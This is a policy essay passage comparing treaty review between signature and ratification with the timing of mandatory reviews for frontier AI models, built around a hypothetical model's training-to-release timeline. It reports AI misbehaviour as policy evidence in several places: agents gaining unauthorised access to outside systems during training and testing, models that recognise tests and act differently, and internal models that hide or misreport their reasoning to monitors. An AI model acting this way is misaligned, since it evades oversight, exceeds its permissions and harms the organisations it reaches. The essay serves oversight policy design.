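### Between signature and ratification

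International law partly protects this interval. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, reprinted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), applies to a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it. The state must refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. For example, a government that has signed a treaty to return a collection of paintings does not have to hand them over yet, but it may not sell them while its parliament considers the text.

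This duty protects the other state, not the parliament. The government could still make the parliament's objection pointless by handing over the paintings early. An AI law would have to protect the reviewer by forbidding the developer to take any step during the review that would leave the reviewer nothing to decide, such as sending the model's parameters to a partner abroad.

Governments can also apply a treaty before ratifying it. Article 25 allows this "provisional application" if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree. The 2010 Act delays only ratification, so it does not prevent this. Britain and the EU first applied their trade agreement provisionally in 2021, and the Gibraltar treaty is a more recent case.

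Ministers signed the Gibraltar treaty on 14 July 2026, laid it before Parliament the same day and applied it from 15 July, the first of the 21 sitting days. Faudone (2026) writes in *Has the Last Wall of Brexit Really Fallen?* that people and vehicles were crossing the border without checks a few minutes after midnight. Later that morning, workers took down the last pieces of the border fence. The next day, in a debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, the opposition's spokesperson complained that Parliament had still not had "a proper debate in Government time".

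The government gave its reasons in the FCDO's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Agreement in respect of Gibraltar* (2026). The EU was bringing in a new system of border checks, so Gibraltar needed its own arrangements quickly, and scrutiny by the British and European parliaments might have lasted until the autumn. A draft had also been available to members at Westminster since 26 February, and the minister told them the signed text was substantially the same. The draft is the government's best argument, because it gave members four and a half months to look for problems before anything changed at the border.

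The formal review came too late to do the same, because the border had been open for 91 days when the report was published. The Lords European Affairs Committee questioned a minister and Gibraltar's chief minister on 15 September and published its report on 14 October, according to UK Parliament.

Britain could still legally have ended provisional application, which a state can do, unless the treaty provides otherwise, by telling the others that it does not intend to join. But over half of Gibraltar's workforce crosses the border every day, and by September an objection would have meant restoring border checks that people no longer went through. The European Parliament was in much the same position. The Gibraltar Chronicle's *UK parliament commences formal treaty scrutiny, breaks included* (2026) reported that a vote there against the treaty would not automatically end provisional application.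 Two of the Parliament's committees recommended consent on 1 December (Gibraltar Chronicle, *European Parliament edges closer to treaty ratification*, 2026), but the full chamber had yet to vote.

A reviewer can therefore keep all its legal powers but lose most of its practical influence once the commitment has begun. This happens with treaties only when governments choose to apply them provisionally, whereas it is the default for AI unless the law puts the waiting period before the commitment begins.

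### A forecast before training

Before a training run, a reviewer can still prevent almost all harm from the model, since nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist. The developer may already have signed contracts for chips and data centres, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that nobody can undo what is already built. However, the developer could use the same chips to train a smaller model or run its existing ones. A refusal would cost it money but leave nothing dangerous behind. The spending would still put pressure on the reviewer, because stopping the run would leave a very expensive building without its main purpose.

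The bigger difficulty is that officials would have no finished model to review, so they would have to infer its abilities from inputs such as computation and data. Each new generation also takes developers beyond the range they have tested. Belfield calculates that GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much training computation as GPT-2, which OpenAI released four years earlier.

Even insiders can be wrong about what they are building. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. If the people closest to the work did not foresee the results, officials reading their plans would hardly have foreseen them. A reviewer might also make the opposite error and refuse a run that would have produced a safe and useful model.

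A review at this stage is more reliable when officials inspect things that require no forecast, such as the company's security, the computers on which it will test the model and its arrangements for halting the run. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no developer had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. That assessment is now two years old, but the need for better security still seems to delay training. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for a recent model so that it could improve security. A compulsory wait could give a company less willing to delay time to make similar improvements.

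### After training, before release

When training ends, the reviewer can test the model itself, but by then thieves can copy it and the company can use it.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls AI systems "trivially copyable". A thief who copies the parameters leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that a developer who decides not to release a dangerous model still has to stop it from getting out. It cites LLaMA, which Meta offered to approved researchers in 2023 and which soon spread online without the company's permission.

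Testing a finished model is also less certain than reading a finished treaty, which may contain an ambiguous clause but whose wording does not change depending on who reads it. CFG warns that an advanced model might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

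Meanwhile, the company's own staff may be using the model. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), developers usually test and use a model internally for weeks or months before a possible release. An older example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished pre-training about seven months before its release in March 2023, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. OpenAI said it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, so a long gap can be a sign of caution.

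Recent examples are less precise. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that the companies appear to have used internally before release, but does not give the length of that use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes a continuing lack of visibility and recommends that companies report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. Adding the date internal use began would be simple and would let outsiders calculate how late a release review starts.

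Some models may never reach such a review. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want training to stop altogether. Mills's sources are anonymous, but there is public evidence of the gap in ability. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

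Researchers expected something like this earlier in the year. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep the models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant predicted that a company would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models that had learned from it. A reviewer who saw only the released models would then not test the stronger one.

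Internal use can also shape later models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as "upstream" of release, because a company that uses its best model to speed up research affects what it builds next and when. A flaw in the first model could affect the design or training of its successor before any outsider has examined either. The paper adds that models used only internally don't receive the public criticism that often leads companies to fix released products.

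### Incidents during training and testing

The most serious known incidents happened even earlier, before the models were in ordinary use inside the company. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's systems were still undergoing training and security tests. No person directed their individual steps, and one of the company's fixes lasted only days after testing restarted. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems, and Rosenbacke and colleagues agree.

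Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been in a test environment run by an outside company.

These cases are a problem for any rule that applies only once a model is finished. A review before internal deployment would have started too late for the OpenAI incident. The Anthropic cases add a difficulty, because a reviewer who tests a model also has to contain it. A government testing body would need a secure site of its own, or supervised access to the developer's, before the review began.

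The evidence for such incidents is now much better than when most of the proposals for release reviews took shape. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists unauthorised access to outside databases among the once hypothetical risks that are now documented concerns. It also identifies an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, who may adopt the wrong policy if they act early and leave the public exposed if they act late. Whoever decides where to put a waiting period faces a similar choice, because reviewers know less early on but can prevent more.

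### What can be taken back

A late review would matter less if the decision were easy to reverse, but treaties vary in how easily a state can withdraw. Under Article 54, a state can withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 allows it only where the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give at least 12 months' notice. The Gibraltar treaty also requires 12 months' notice.

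A hosted model runs on computers the company controls, so a bad release can be quicker to reverse than a bad treaty. Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June 2026 without waiting a year, and some customers presumably had to find a replacement quickly.

| Commitment | How to end it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty under provisional application | Notify the other parties, unless the treaty provides otherwise | Changes already made, such as a dismantled border |
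| Treaty in force | Withdraw where permitted, often after 12 months' notice | Obligations during the notice period and the effects of past cooperation |
| Model in internal use | Stop using it | Stolen copies, software it wrote and later models it helped to build |
| Hosted model | Close the service | Harm already done, and the company's continued internal use |
| Open weights | No way to recall them | Every downloaded copy |

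Closing the service does not undo an attack that a customer has already carried out, and it may limit what attackers can do only temporarily. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a general index of ability from the research group Epoch AI. If officials ordered a company to withdraw a model on the day of its release, a model of similar general ability might be free to download about four months later. The gap could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill. Withdrawal would still give defenders time to prepare.

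A developer cannot withdraw open weights after publishing them, because downloaded copies stay in use. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision has to come before it is made. For open weights, this means before publication at the latest.

### A fixed text and a changing model

A treaty also stays roughly the same after Parliament reviews it. Under Article 39 the parties have to agree to any amendment, so ministers cannot rewrite a clause on their own.

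Some treaties allow their content to change. The Gibraltar treaty requires Gibraltar to follow certain EU laws as the EU updates them, so Parliament reviewed a list of laws without knowing their future wording. But the treaty sets out a process in which the two sides notify each other of changes and Gibraltar can refuse one, although a refusal may end the whole treaty unless a joint council decides otherwise.

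A developer can retrain a model after a review without anyone's agreement, and users can modify it too. CFG cites research in which training a model on a small number of harmful examples, for about $200, removed its safeguards. It also notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found that adding tools and supporting software could give a model dangerous abilities. These are early examples, and the prices and methods will have changed, but the examples still show that a reviewer who tests a model by itself may not learn what it can do as part of a larger system.

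CFG also expects models that keep learning while people use them. A review of such a model would start to go out of date on the first day of use, even if the developer changed nothing. The reviewer would need to test the model repeatedly, or approve limits on what it may learn, much as the Gibraltar treaty limits which EU laws can change Gibraltar's obligations.

The internal version may also differ from the public one. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* defines internal use to include any version of a released model that has greater abilities, wider access or fewer safety filters. A reviewer who had cleared the public version would know little about how the internal one behaved.

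### Where to put a 30-day wait

A hypothetical company plans to train a model called Alder in 2027, use it internally, then offer it as an online service and publish its parameters.

| Date | Event without any wait |
|---|---|
| 4 January | Training begins |
| 30 April | Training ends and final testing begins |
| 10 May | Programmers and researchers start using Alder in their ordinary work |
| 1 September | The company opens the service and publishes the parameters |

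Alder is therefore in internal use for 114 days before release. Now suppose the law requires one 30-day wait, that the company gives notice on the day it would otherwise have acted, and that every later event is delayed by 30 days.

| Wait | Dates | What the reviewer can examine | Days of internal use before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 January to 3 February | The plan, the security and the testing arrangements | 114 |
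| Before internal use | 10 May to 9 June | The trained model and the controls on staff access | 114, all after the review |
| Before release | 1 September to 1 October | The model, its record in internal use and its public safeguards | 144 |

The release date is 1 October in every case, so the company loses the same 30 days of sales wherever the wait falls. But the reviewer's chances of preventing harm depend heavily on where it falls.

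| Possible harm | Wait before training | Wait before internal use | Wait before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder gets into another company's computers during training | Could require better isolation | Too late | Too late |
| A thief copies the parameters in the first week after training | Could require better security | Too late | Too late |
| Alder damages the company's systems while doing ordinary work | Only if the plan gives some warning | Could find the fault or restrict Alder's access | Too late |
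| Alder passes a flaw to a successor that it helps to build | Only if the plan gives some warning | Could find the flaw or forbid this use | Probably too late |
| A customer uses the service for a cyberattack | Only if the plan gives some warning | Could find the ability, but public safeguards may be unfinished | Could require better safeguards |
| Someone removes the safeguards from the published parameters | Only if the plan gives some warning | Could find the ability and warn against publication | Could stop publication |

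A wait before release could prevent only the last two harms. It would give the reviewer the most evidence, including evidence from almost four months of internal use, but the third and fourth harms could happen during those months. Letting the review overlap with the company's preparations would change little. If the company submitted Alder on 2 August to keep its release date of 1 September, the model would still have been in internal use for 84 days when the review began.

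Only the wait before training could prevent the first two harms, and it would do so through practical security requirements. How much it helps against the others depends on how well they can be predicted in advance. If the training data included a large collection of research on dangerous viruses, for example, the reviewer could ask the company to remove it, but the review would miss a danger that nobody had predicted.

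If the law allowed only one wait, it would probably work best before internal use. The reviewer would have a real model to test, the company would not yet depend on it, and the findings would also help with the later decision on release. The main weakness is that the model could still be stolen while it waits for review. For a company that releases its models quickly and uses them little internally, a wait before release would work nearly as well.

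### Several short reviews

The strongest reply is that a law can require reviews at several stages, each aimed at the harms it is best placed to prevent. Belfield's proposals include a risk assessment before training, independent tests during it and a decision by the regulator before release. If the final tests did not show the model to be acceptably safe, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

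For Alder, the law could divide the 30 days into three ten-day waits. In January the reviewer would check the company's security and its testing plan. In May it would test the model before staff began to use it and compare the results with the company's forecast. In late summer it would examine the public safeguards and anything that had changed since May. The comparison would be useful in itself, because a company whose models regularly exceeded its forecasts would need closer attention the next time.

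This would give the reviewer more work on the same budget. At 12 models a year, CAISI has roughly $830,000 per evaluation, and three reviews per model would cut that to about $280,000 per review. CAISI need not divide the money equally, because reading a plan costs less than testing a model.

Short reviews are also more likely to miss rare behaviour. Anthropic found four incidents in about 141,000 test records, or roughly one in 35,000. If another model misbehaved at the same rate, and each test were independent, a reviewer who ran 1,000 tests would have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − (1 − 1/35,000)^1,000). A 50 per cent chance would take about 24,000 tests. Reviewers should do better than this by looking where trouble is likely, but dividing one long review into three leaves less time for each search.

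Repeated approval could also weaken the reviewer's position. By late summer, officials who had cleared Alder twice would have to explain why they were now objecting, and the company would have spent most of its budget. The law could reduce this problem by limiting what each clearance meant. Permission to train, for instance, would cover security and testing arrangements but would not imply approval for release.

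The 30 days would probably be better divided unequally. The company could send the plan to the reviewer several weeks before training, while it was still preparing its computers, so that this review normally caused no delay. Most of the 30 days could then come before internal use, when the reviewer has the most to learn and can still prevent most of the harm. If a hosted service had not changed since May, a few days before release would be enough to check its safeguards. Publishing the parameters should require a longer review, because the company could not correct a mistake afterwards.

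Even three waits would not cover the training run, which would last almost four months for Alder. An outside evaluator with permanent access, as Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September, could watch for trouble during training and would already know the model when the May review began. The evaluator would also need a way to have the run paused, since the next scheduled review might be months away.
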